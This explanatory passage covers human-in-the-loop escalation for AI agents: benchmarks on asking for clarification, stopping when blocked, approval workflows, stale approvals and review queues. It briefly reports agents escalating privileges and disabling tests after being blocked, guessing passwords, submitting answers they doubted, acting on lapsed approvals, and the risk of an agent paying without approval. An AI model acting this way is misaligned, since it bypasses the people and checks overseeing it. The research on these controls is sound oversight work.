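The two-turn test also makes escalation look easier than it is, because the model only has to answer a direct question about whether to escalate, whereas in ordinary work the agent has to raise the question itself. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, compared the two situations on 48 scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, first judged a proposed action and then carried out the task with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask the user less often when acting than when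 judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although the option to ask was always available.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways (the acting version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission). Across five equivalent wordings of the question, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. An operator who tests an agent by asking "would you check with someone before doing this?" could get an answer that is much more cautious than the agent's later behaviour.

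Explicit rules worked far better. When a written policy determined the answer, the three models Pochampally tested were right 97 to 100% of the time. If refunds over $100 need approval, the shop should write that rule down for the agent as well as enforcing it in the gate.

### Noticing that something is missing

The best argument for letting the agent decide when to ask is that people can't write rules for gaps they didn't foresee. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) measure whether agents notice such gaps. They use 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators put three to five *blockers* in each task, which are facts that the agent needs and can't find or guess. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information (a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit), 36% are ambiguous requests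 (which countries count as the Middle East?) and 22% are contradictions.

Agents discover most blockers only after they start working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. A form that collects all the agent's questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, which is another language model with a list of the blockers. If a question targets one of them, the colleague supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark scores the questions on *precision*, the share that hit a blocker, and *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent asked about. Ask-F1 combines them:

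Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a task has four blockers and the agent asks three questions, two of which identify different blockers, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.50 and its Ask-F1 is 0.57. An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five blockers would have an Ask-F1 of 0.145, because its precision would be 8%.

The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them.

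| Model | Work | Full information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
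| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so one that finds three out of four usually fails.

Trinh and colleagues found three patterns in the failures. The GPT models mostly didn't notice the gap and worked confidently from a wrong belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that didn't exist according to the documentation. Claude often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. In eight of the 20 database failures that a model judge attributed to pursuing the wrong goal, Claude had evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it instead of asking. Gemini asked many broad questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, and about two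 thirds of them didn't address the gap.

A confidence gate would probably help most with Claude's pattern, because the agent already has doubts but doesn't act on them. It would do little for the GPT pattern, since an agent that hasn't noticed a gap is likely to report high confidence.

Training can improve the habit of asking. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a new blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each one that missed or repeated an earlier question, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers found. Even without the final reward, a question pays off if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting, so the reward sets an implicit threshold of its own. An operator whose staff are expensive to interrupt could raise the penalty. (Training that rewards fewer escalations pushes the other way.)

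On held-out tasks, precision, recall and the share of tasks solved rose after training. Training on database work also improved the model's questions in software work, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical database problems. But each of these tests had only 30 tasks.

### Newer models and different instructions

Models have improved much on this benchmark since it came out. In June 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page solved about 28% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. By October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The leading score is about what the April models achieved when given all the information. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) lists asking for clarification and checking in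 before important steps among the model's abilities.

The newer models must be finding most of the blockers, since the tasks are almost impossible to pass otherwise. But the ranking doesn't show how many questions they needed to ask, and every question that goes to a shop's staff takes their time. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the gain could come from training on similar ones.

The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the model itself. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial coding products. With custom instructions and an added question tool, the share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded to blunt orders, such as a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers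 from existing code. An instruction that works for one agent may do little for another, so the shop would have to test instructions on its own agent.

### Agents that don't stop

An agent can also have all the facts it needs and still be unable to finish. Suppose the payment service rejects the kettle refund because the agent's account isn't allowed to pay out more than $50. The agent should report this after a check or two. It shouldn't try the payment 30 more times, and it certainly shouldn't split the refund into two $30 payments to get around the limit.

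In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of situation in 102 software repair tasks. They introduced faults such as a read-only folder or a missing package and gave each agent up to 80 steps. For each fault, they defined the evidence that would show the agent it needed outside help. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an edit refused, saw that the administrator owned the folder, and tried and failed to change the permissions. By step 5 it had enough evidence to stop, but it then tried to gain administrator rights and disable the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

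Continuing like this after gathering enough evidence to justify stopping is *over-persistence*. Stopping before gathering that evidence, or without retrying a fault that would clear by itself, is *premature handoff*. An agent that escalated at the first error would never over-persist, but it would fail on every temporary fault.

Across eight models, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a lasting fault, after an average of about 7.5 steps. The researchers then compared runs with and without a tool for escalating to a person.

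| Runs with a lasting fault | No escalation tool | With escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after the evidence was sufficient | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and tampering with tests, and every one the study detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Even without the tool, agents could end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so having an honest way to stop doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, the tool came with instructions on when to use it, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

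The effect depended heavily on the model. The share of runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of its runs with a lasting fault. The tool also caused a few premature handoffs. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

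Chen and colleagues gave Qwen a monitor that looks for patterns in tool results, such as a refused edit followed by a refused permission change on the same file. When it finds one, it prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible and provides a partly completed request for help. The agent still decides what to do. On 102 new tasks, the agent escalated in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3% without the monitor. Once a script had fixed the fault, the agent completed the repair in 21.8% of runs, up from 7.6%. Its success on tasks without faults hardly changed.

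A model judge found that almost all of the requests for help named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. A refund reviewer would need to know, for instance, whether the agent had promised the customer $60. The shop could add a required field for what the agent has done and checked.

### When to combine them

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) combines fixed rules, a confidence threshold and the model's own judgment in an assistant for sales quotes. Code sends a quote to a manager if the discount or profit margin breaks company policy. For other quotes, a language model decides whether to commit to the quote and whether to involve the manager, and it passes the case to the salesperson if its confidence in either answer is too low. In a simulation with 1,512 decisions, the rules sent 42.5% to the manager, 19.5% went to the salesperson,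 and the system settled the remaining 38% itself.

The rules missed 49 quotes that turned out to be risky because costs rose the next day. The model escalated 11 of these to the manager and the confidence threshold sent 23 to the salesperson, so together they caught 34. The manager also received 90 unnecessary escalations.

The cost rule shows whether the extra reviews are worth their cost. If the shop's agent flags refunds that the gate would have let through, reviewing them saves money when more than 5% of them are wrong. Suppose the agent flags 20 of the 700 high-scoring refunds a day, and two of those 20 are wrong. The reviews cost $60 and prevent $120 in losses. If only 1% of the flagged refunds were wrong, the same rate as for the rest, the shop would lose money by reviewing them.

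For routine refunds where the order record contains every relevant fact, a gate with a tested score is probably enough. Agent judgment is worth adding when a task takes many steps, when customers leave out details, or when the shop has too few past cases to calibrate a score. In those cases, the agent should be able to add an escalation but never cancel one that the gate or a fixed rule requires. Software can also prompt the agent in situations known to cause problems, for example by telling it to ask which kettle is cracked whenever the order lookup returns two kettles.

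The agent's questions need a different reply from its proposals. Agents in Pochampally's tests went ahead 97.5% of the time after a plain "yes" to a simple permission question, but only a third of the time after a plain "yes" to a question about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer "now or on Monday?". A review screen with only approve, edit and reject buttons would have the same problem, so the reviewer also needs a text box.

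Before the shop relies on the agent to ask, it can take 50 old complaints, delete from each a fact that decided it, and count how often the agent notices. The shop should mix in 50 complete complaints to see how often the agent asks needlessly. The agent should handle both sets as ordinary work, with the model, instructions and tools it will have in service, because each of these can change how often it asks.

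## Waiting for approval or carrying on with other work

After escalating a proposal, an agent can stop and wait for an answer, or set the proposal aside and carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. Alternatively, the agent can act first and have a person review the action afterwards.

Stopping makes sense when the approver is already in the conversation. If the agent asks a customer in a live chat which of her two kettles is cracked, she will probably answer within a minute, and the agent can't do much for her until she does. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a simple confirmation prompt when the person using the application is also the approver. If the reviewers are separate staff, it recommends a workflow that pauses and resumes when their answer arrives.

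Parking suits most of the shop's refunds, because the reviewer works elsewhere and the next customer's complaint has nothing to do with this one.

Acting first suits actions that are easy to undo and lose their value if delayed, such as putting a hold on a parcel that may be going to the wrong address. If the reviewer disagrees, the shop releases the parcel and has lost about an hour. The later review still has to happen while the action can be undone. If the shop can only cancel a payment until midnight, reviewing it the next morning takes as much work as reviewing it that evening but recovers much less.

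### The time that parking saves

Suppose an agent has ten refund cases that take 5 minutes each. Cases 2, 5 and 8 go to review, and each answer takes 30 minutes to arrive. If the agent waits for each answer before continuing, it works for 50 minutes and waits for 90, so it finishes the last case after 140 minutes. If it moves on to the next case while the three proposals are under review, it finishes its own work on all ten cases after 50 minutes, and the last answer arrives after 70.

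| Escalated case | Agent sends the proposal | Answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute 10 | Minute 40 |
| 5 | Minute 25 | Minute 55 |
| 8 | Minute 40 | Minute 70 |

The 70-minute figure is based on the reviews running in parallel and an approved refund going out instantly. If a single reviewer handled the cases one after another and needed the full 30 minutes for each, the answers would arrive at minutes 40, 70 and 100.

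Parking helps the customers behind the second one. The tenth, for example, gets a refund at minute 50 instead of minute 140. The second customer gets an answer at minute 40 either way.

### Deciding what may continue

Now suppose cases 8 and 9 come from the same customer. Case 8 is a refund for a kettle, and case 9 is a refund for its delivery charge, which the shop pays back only if it refunds the kettle. The agent can't settle case 9 until it knows the outcome of case 8, so it does case 10 first. It finishes case 10 at minute 45, waits until minute 70, and completes case 9 at minute 75.

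It also helps to start with cases that others depend on. If the agent had started with case 8, the answer would have arrived at minute 35, in time for case 9, and the whole batch would have taken 60 minutes.

A *dependency graph* records these relationships. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every step that needs its result. While a proposal waits for approval, the software holds every step that depends on it, directly or through other steps, and lets everything else run. The same method works within a single case.

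| Step in the kettle case | What it needs | While the refund waits |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer that a colleague is checking the claim | The complaint | Runs |
| Check whether the same kettle is in stock | The order record | Runs |
| Email the customer the refund amount | The refund decision | Held |
| Close the ticket | The refund decision and the email | Held |

The held steps should take their details from the reviewer's decision, not from the original proposal. If the reviewer rejects the refund, the agent needs to send a different email and perhaps change its plan.

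The agent can also prepare a held step without carrying it out. It could draft the delivery refund, assuming the reviewer will approve the kettle refund, then release the draft at minute 70. About 82% of the refunds that go to review are right (247 of 300 a day), so the draft would usually be usable. If it isn't, the agent has wasted 5 minutes.

A graph contains only the dependencies that someone has recorded. Two refunds for the same order may look unrelated if one complaint came by email and the other by chat. Refunds to different customers can also affect each other if they count towards the same daily cap. The shop can catch the first problem by making every refund depend on any open refund for the same order. But it can't list every dependency in advance, so the system also needs a check just before the money goes out.

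Some steps wait for a fact instead of a person. For example, the refund might depend on the warehouse scanning the returned kettle. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this deferring and gives each deferral a deadline. If the scan hasn't happened by then, the system reconsiders the case and may send it to a person.

The shop can give each case its own run of the agent and have ordinary software start the next run when one pauses. The language model then doesn't have to manage several jobs at once. Models normally follow a single loop of reading, thinking and calling tools. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) got existing models to run parallel lines of work with shared memory, but the models couldn't yet reliably define those lines of work themselves.

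To continue within the same case, the agent needs a tool that doesn't block. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, if a tool call needs approval, it immediately returns an approval ID and an estimated waiting time. The agent can then do something else or tell the customer about the delay, and the system notifies the agent when the decision arrives.

### Saving the work and picking it up again

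A proposal may wait for minutes or over a weekend, and the server may restart in the meantime. The system therefore has to store everything it needs to continue. For the kettle refund, the sequence is:

1. Save the agent's state, including the conversation, the order record and its place in the task.
2. Create a pending record with an ID, the exact action ($60 to the card that paid for the order), the evidence, the policy version, the people who may approve it and an expiry time.
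3. Notify a reviewer.
4. Match the answer to the pending record by its ID and resume the agent.
5. Close the record, so that nobody can use the same approval again.

The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and the files before it announces a pause, so a reviewer can't answer a question about work that a crash has wiped out. It also computes the request's identifier partly from the choices offered, so changing the choices creates a new request and the system can recognize an answer to the old one. AWS similarly recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, its sources and its likely consequences before notifying anyone.

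Three widely used tools implement these steps differently.

**LangGraph**, a framework for building agents, saves a paused program's state under a thread ID and waits indefinitely. LangChain, the company behind it, warns in the documentation that a resumed program restarts the step in which it paused from the beginning. Suppose one step emails the customer that a colleague is checking the claim, then asks for approval. When the answer arrives, the step starts again and the customer gets a second email. Putting the email in a separate step or after the pause prevents this.

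**OpenAI's Agents SDK** pauses the run at the end of a turn and returns a list of all the tool calls that need approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the application can store the run as text in a database and load it later. It can also resolve some of the approvals and let those calls continue while the others wait. Because the SDK can change during a long wait, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and keeping the old version installed alongside the new one.

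**Temporal** is a workflow engine that keeps long processes going through crashes and restarts. It stores a history of each process and replays it to rebuild the process when an answer arrives. A waiting process uses no computing time. The sample agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* accepts an approval only if its request ID matches that of the pending request.

Cloudflare's tool for agents that write and run code avoids the duplicate email in another way. After an approval, it runs the same code again but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so the email isn't sent twice, as Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes. However, a replayed order lookup presumably returns the order as it was before the wait, so the program shouldn't rely on that result for the payment.

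### When nobody answers

Every pending record needs an expiry time that fits the reviewers' working pattern. Temporal's sample agent cancels the action after five minutes by default. That suits a demonstration, but it would have cancelled all three escalated refunds in the ten-case example. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, alert a manager after 24 hours and stop waiting after seven days.

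When a record expires, the system can reject the proposal, approve it or give it to someone else. Neither automatic answer is attractive for the shop. If nobody reviewed a day's 300 escalated refunds and the system approved them all, it would pay out 53 wrong refunds, totaling $3,180. If it rejected them all, it would refuse 247 customers who were owed money. The two policies would cost the same if each wrongful refusal cost the shop about $13 in repeat complaints and lost business. Reviewing the refunds costs $900.

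| If the time runs out | Suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Payments, deletions and other actions that are safe to leave undone | Customers lose out because the shop is short of staff |
| Approve | Low-cost actions where doing nothing is worse | A backlog turns the gate off |
| Reassign | Most proposals, as a first response | The backup may not answer either |

Default approval is especially risky because anyone who can fill the queue can get proposals approved. It makes more sense for cases like the parcel hold, where a doubtful parcel would otherwise leave the building if no one responded. Even there, acting first and reviewing later achieves the same result without the delay.

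Reassignment needs a final fallback. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* gives an example for Temporal that passes an unanswered request to a backup approver and rejects it if the backup also misses the deadline. By default, the first reminder and the deadline both fall 24 hours after the request, so the reminder would come too late to be useful. The submitter can also withdraw a request, which the shop would need if a customer found that the kettle worked after all.

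AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. The agent can then tell the customer that the refund claim is still open, rather than refused, and put it back in the queue the next morning. The shop should record an expired proposal as expired, not as rejected. Otherwise, refunds that nobody reviewed will count as mistakes when the shop next tests the agent's confidence scores.

### How a late approval goes wrong

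An approval is a decision about one action at one moment. By the time the agent acts on it, either may have changed.

The action may have changed since the reviewer saw it. The reviewer might approve $60, and the agent might then reread the complaint and change the amount to $90. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for approval flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as a script or a policy, had changed.

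The reviewer may also withdraw an approval while the order stays the same. A check that only looks for changes to the order will then let the refund through. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. When the models received no notice that an approval had lapsed, they mostly went ahead, even if they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

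In an experiment on software publishing, code from the first three models passed its tests, but the approval to publish lapsed before release. A publishing service that checked only the code allowed all twelve releases. A service that also checked the approval blocked all twelve, and in 11 of those cases the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. The instructions had named that alternative, so the experiment shows that a refusal needn't end the task, but not that agents would find a fallback on their own.

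Checking each condition separately isn't enough either. Suppose one reviewer approves the refund, the order then changes, and a second reviewer approves the refund on the updated order but later withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current order would find both, because the first approval is still live and the second was for the current order. But neither approval is valid, so Santos-Grueiro's method requires a single approval to satisfy every condition.

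### Checking whether the world has changed

Many databases give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The simplest protection is to note the number when the agent reads the order and refuse the refund if the number has changed since. This stops the refund if another agent has already refunded the same kettle, but it also stops a valid refund if a colleague has only added a note about the courier.

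A *predicate check* tests the facts that matter instead. For the kettle, it might require that the order is paid, that nobody has already refunded it and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of check on 16 computing operations, such as deleting files and granting access. They made scripted changes to a real database just before each action took effect.

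| Check before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the required facts still hold? | 0% | 0% |
| Facts checked first, action carried out separately | Not reported | 45.5% |

The last row shows that the timing of the check is critical. If the software checks the order and then sends the refund as a separate step, another refund can go through in between. The 45.5% is as bad as having no check, but the researchers deliberately made changes during that gap, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. The safe checks were part of the same database operation as the write.

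The predicate check was also limited to the facts on its list. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that the conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. The shop's conditions could easily miss that a customer has already recovered the $60 through her bank, because that information is in another system.

The version number must come from the software that read the record, not from the language model. In a replay of proposals by three small models, a version check that used the model's number allowed unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions. One model, Phi-4-mini, often output a different number from the one in its input. If the order is at version 17 but the model writes 18, and another refund then moves the order to version 18, the check passes even though the order has changed.

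For refunds, the shop could use the predicate check and accept some risk from missing conditions. For expensive redirections, it could also require that the version be unchanged. A harmless change would then sometimes trigger another $3 review, but that is much less than the $600 a mistake would cost.

Approval also shouldn't override the other rules. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval updates the system's records, and the system then evaluates the action again instead of starting it directly. For the shop, an approved refund still has to fit within the daily cap when it goes out.

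### The four checks of Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to enforce approvals at the moment of action. The system adds each decision, together with the evidence behind it, to a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. A small program called the commit adapter then makes four checks before it carries out the action:

1. **The workflow passed through the right approval step.** If refunds on opened goods need a supervisor, an ordinary reviewer's approval doesn't count, and neither does an approval from a different branch of the workflow. Trusted software records the route that the workflow took, so the language model can't invent it.
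2. **The decision used the right policy and records.** The system fixes a policy version and a view of the ledger when the transaction begins, and the decision has to match both.
3. **The action is exactly what the reviewer approved.** The ledger stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. If the reviewer cuts $60 to $30, the ledger stores fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the $30 refund can go out.
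4. **Any substitute for a fresh review is valid.** If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automation rule, that approval or rule has to meet its own conditions.

If a check fails, the adapter blocks the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that none of the coding agents, policy tools and workflow engines they surveyed provided all four checks without extra work.

The checks are useless if the agent can bypass the adapter. When a person pressed the refund button, the same login approved and made the payment. An agent may hold the payment credential while a reviewer clicks "approve" on another screen, so it could pay without approval. The design therefore requires that only the adapter hold the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. The agent must also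 be unable to approve its own requests. In AWS's version, the approval application holds the credentials that resume the workflow.

The four checks miss some changes that can make an approval stale. They don't detect whether someone else has refunded the order during the wait. And because the system fixes the policy version at the start, a stricter returns policy adopted an hour later wouldn't by itself block the refund. The shop would still need to check the current order and have a rule for restarting pending refunds when the policy changes.

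### Preventing a second payment

A refund can go out twice even if it was approved only once. Suppose the adapter sends the $60 and the connection drops before the payment service confirms. The customer may then get $120 if the adapter retries, or nothing if it doesn't.

An *idempotency key* solves this if the payment service supports it. The adapter attaches a unique key to the request and reuses it for every retry. The service recognizes a key it has already processed and doesn't pay again.

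Guarded Commits derives the key from the hash of the decision record, so every retry of an approved refund has the same key, even after a restart. A new approval creates a new record and a new key, so the customer can still get a second refund for another item. The key can't prevent a duplicate refund if the same refund is approved twice, which is another reason to check the order itself.

In the reverse failure, the payment can go through without the system recording it, so the ledger reads as if nothing has happened. Guarded Commits then blocks further actions on that order or requests a new review. Phillip recommends building the key from the workflow's ID and the step's name, and checking the external service's current state before acting.

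### Reusing earlier approvals

If a reviewer has already approved an identical request, the shop might save $3 by reusing the decision. Some tools offer standing approvals, but these are an imprecise way to do this. OpenAI's SDK can keep a tool approved for the rest of a run, so someone who approves one refund this way also approves any others the agent proposes in that run. AWS advises limiting such approvals to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and never approving a whole type of operation without limits.

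Guarded Commits is much stricter. It reuses a decision only if the policy version is the same, the relevant context matches exactly after minor tidying, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. It also writes a new ledger entry for each reuse. The entry must trace back to an original decision by a person or an approved rule, so one reused approval can't become the basis for another.

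Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by replaying 271,035 records of past human decisions and comparing what people decided with what the system would have done if it had skipped the review. "Rules" in the table are automation rules, such as one that skips review for documentation-only changes.

| Records | Number | Reviews skipped by reuse | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among all skipped reviews |
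|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The translation rule skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed terminology and structure checks. It added 8.21 percentage points to the share of reviews skipped and 5.20 points to overall disagreement with human decisions. People had therefore changed the translation in about 63% of the reviews that the rule removed, where the rule would have published it as it was.

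Disagreement doesn't always mean the rule was wrong. Reuse alone, which required the same source text, still disagreed with the human record in about 32% of the cases it skipped, so people often treated identical passages differently. Keyword patterns could explain only 13.8% of the translation disagreements. Most of these involved awkward phrasing or word order, and it is unknown how serious the rest were. Even so, the rule was clearly too broad, and the ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreements to it.

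The evidence for the whole design is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't run it in a live system or compare it with an existing approval process. They tested the check on workflow routes with 999 artificial workflows. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the savings from reuse are only potential. The replay shows that software can rebuild the records and find a bad rule, but not that the design would prevent more bad actions in live use.

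Before adopting its own rule, the shop can run the same kind of replay on refunds it has already reviewed. It would pick out those the rule would have let through without review and count how many were wrong. By the same cost comparison as before, skipping these reviews saves money only if fewer than 5% of those refunds were wrong.

### Undoing actions

If the agent acts before the review and the reviewer then says no, the action has to be undone. This can also happen with a parked proposal, for example if the agent sends a replacement kettle too early. A database can cancel an unfinished transaction, but the payment service, the courier and the email provider don't share a transaction.

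The usual solution is a *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. It splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

| Action already taken | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund that hasn't settled | Cancel the payment | Little or nothing |
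| Refund that has settled | Ask the customer to return it | Some or all of the $60 |
| Replacement kettle in transit | Recall the parcel | The cost of postage |
| Email promising $60 | Send a correction | An annoyed customer |

Tallam sorts actions by whether the operator can compensate them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last kind.

The shop has to prepare for compensation before it acts. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes two tasks: finding the operation that reverses each tool call, and finding the inputs that operation needs. To cancel a refund, for instance, the shop needs the payment ID, so it has to save that ID when it sends the payment. An agent that only has instructions to recover from failures has to work out both from the conversation and the tool descriptions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two more systematic approaches. SagaLLM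 prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse.

Researchers differ on whether compensation needs its own approval. In Tallam's design, a policy that permits an action also permits its reversal if the conditions for the action no longer hold. In *Agent libOS* (2026), any compensation would be a separate operation with its own authorization. For the shop, the answer could depend on how the compensation affects the customer. Cancelling an unsettled payment soon after the mistake is fairly harmless, but charging $60 to her card a week later is a new action that can itself be wrong, so it should go through the gate.

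The software also needs to avoid compensating twice, or compensating for an action that never happened. If it reverses the same $60 refund twice, it takes $120 from the customer, and if the refund never went through, it takes $60 that she never received. It should therefore confirm that the refund was paid and use an idempotency key for the reversal.

These methods are still uncommon in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. It recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that one page of its returns policy was wrong, it can use these links to find the refunds that relied on that page without checking every refund since the page went up.

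## Keeping the review queue from growing

An agent that keeps working while its proposals await review can add them to the queue faster than people can review them. Stopping for each answer would limit the agent to one waiting proposal at a time.

### How long proposals wait

The *arrival rate* is the number of proposals that enter the queue per hour, and the *service rate* is the number that one reviewer can handle per hour. At 4 minutes a review, each of the shop's three reviewers can handle 15 an hour, for a combined 45. The 300 daily escalations arrive at 37.5 an hour. *Utilization* is the arrival rate divided by the reviewers' combined service rate, which is 83% here.

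When cases arrive faster than reviewers can resolve them, the queue grows for as long as the load lasts. tianpan.co's *The Human Review Queue Is Your P0 SLA*, a practitioner's blog post, gives the example of reviewers who can resolve 60 cases an hour and receive 90. The backlog grows by 30 cases every hour, so the wait keeps getting longer instead of levelling off at 50% higher.

Queues also form below 100%, because complaints come in clusters and some reviews take much longer than others. The M/M/3 model describes this for three reviewers who share one queue. It assumes that proposals arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review starts is

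chance that all reviewers are busy / (combined service rate − arrival rate).

If *a* is the arrival rate divided by one reviewer's service rate, and *u* is the utilization, the chance that all three are busy is

*X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *X*), where *X* = *a*³ / (6(1 − *u*)).

With 300 escalations a day, *a* is 2.5 and the chance is 70%. Dividing that chance by the spare capacity of 7.5 reviews an hour gives 0.094 hours, or about 6 minutes. The second row of the table adds the 20 daily audits suggested earlier.

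| Reviews needed per day | Utilization | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 6 minutes | 3.5 |
| 320 | 89% | 10 minutes | 6.4 |
| 350 | 97% | 46 minutes | 33 |
| 400 | 111% | Keeps rising | Grows by 5 an hour |

Going from 300 to 350 adds a sixth to the work but makes the wait eight times as long, because it uses up most of the spare capacity. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait at 350 from 46 minutes to under 2.

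The last column follows from *Little's law*, by which the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. At 37.5 arrivals an hour and 0.094 hours each, the average is 3.5 proposals. The law holds regardless of the review order or how much review times vary, so the shop can work out the average wait by counting the queue a few times an hour.

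The waits in the table assume a steady state, in which the queue has run at constant rates for long enough that its starting length no longer matters. Reaching that state takes a few hours with 300 escalations a day, but on the order of 100 working hours with 350. If the reviewers start each morning with an empty queue, the average wait over an eight-hour day with 350 escalations is roughly 15 minutes. Uneven arrivals, by contrast, make waits longer than the table shows. If 60 proposals an hour arrive for two hours around lunchtime, about 30 are waiting by the end of the rush, even on a day with only 300 in total.

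Splitting the queue can also lengthen the wait. If each of the shop's reviewers had a separate queue for one kind of complaint, the average wait at 300 a day would rise from 6 minutes to 20, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. Specialists may work faster, and tianpan.co claims a gain of 30 to 40% but gives no source. By the same arithmetic, the shop's reviewers would have to work about 30% faster to bring the average wait back to 6 minutes.

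### Choosing what to review next

The order of review affects which items wait longer, but it doesn't change the average wait as long as it doesn't depend on how long each review will take.

| Item | Arrived | Expected loss | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund scored 0.60, parked | 11:20 | $24 | 17:00, the time promised to the customer |
| Refund scored 0.90, already paid | 11:40 | $6 | Midnight, when the payment settles |
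| Parcel redirection scored 0.98, parked | 11:50 | $12 | 12:10, when the van leaves |

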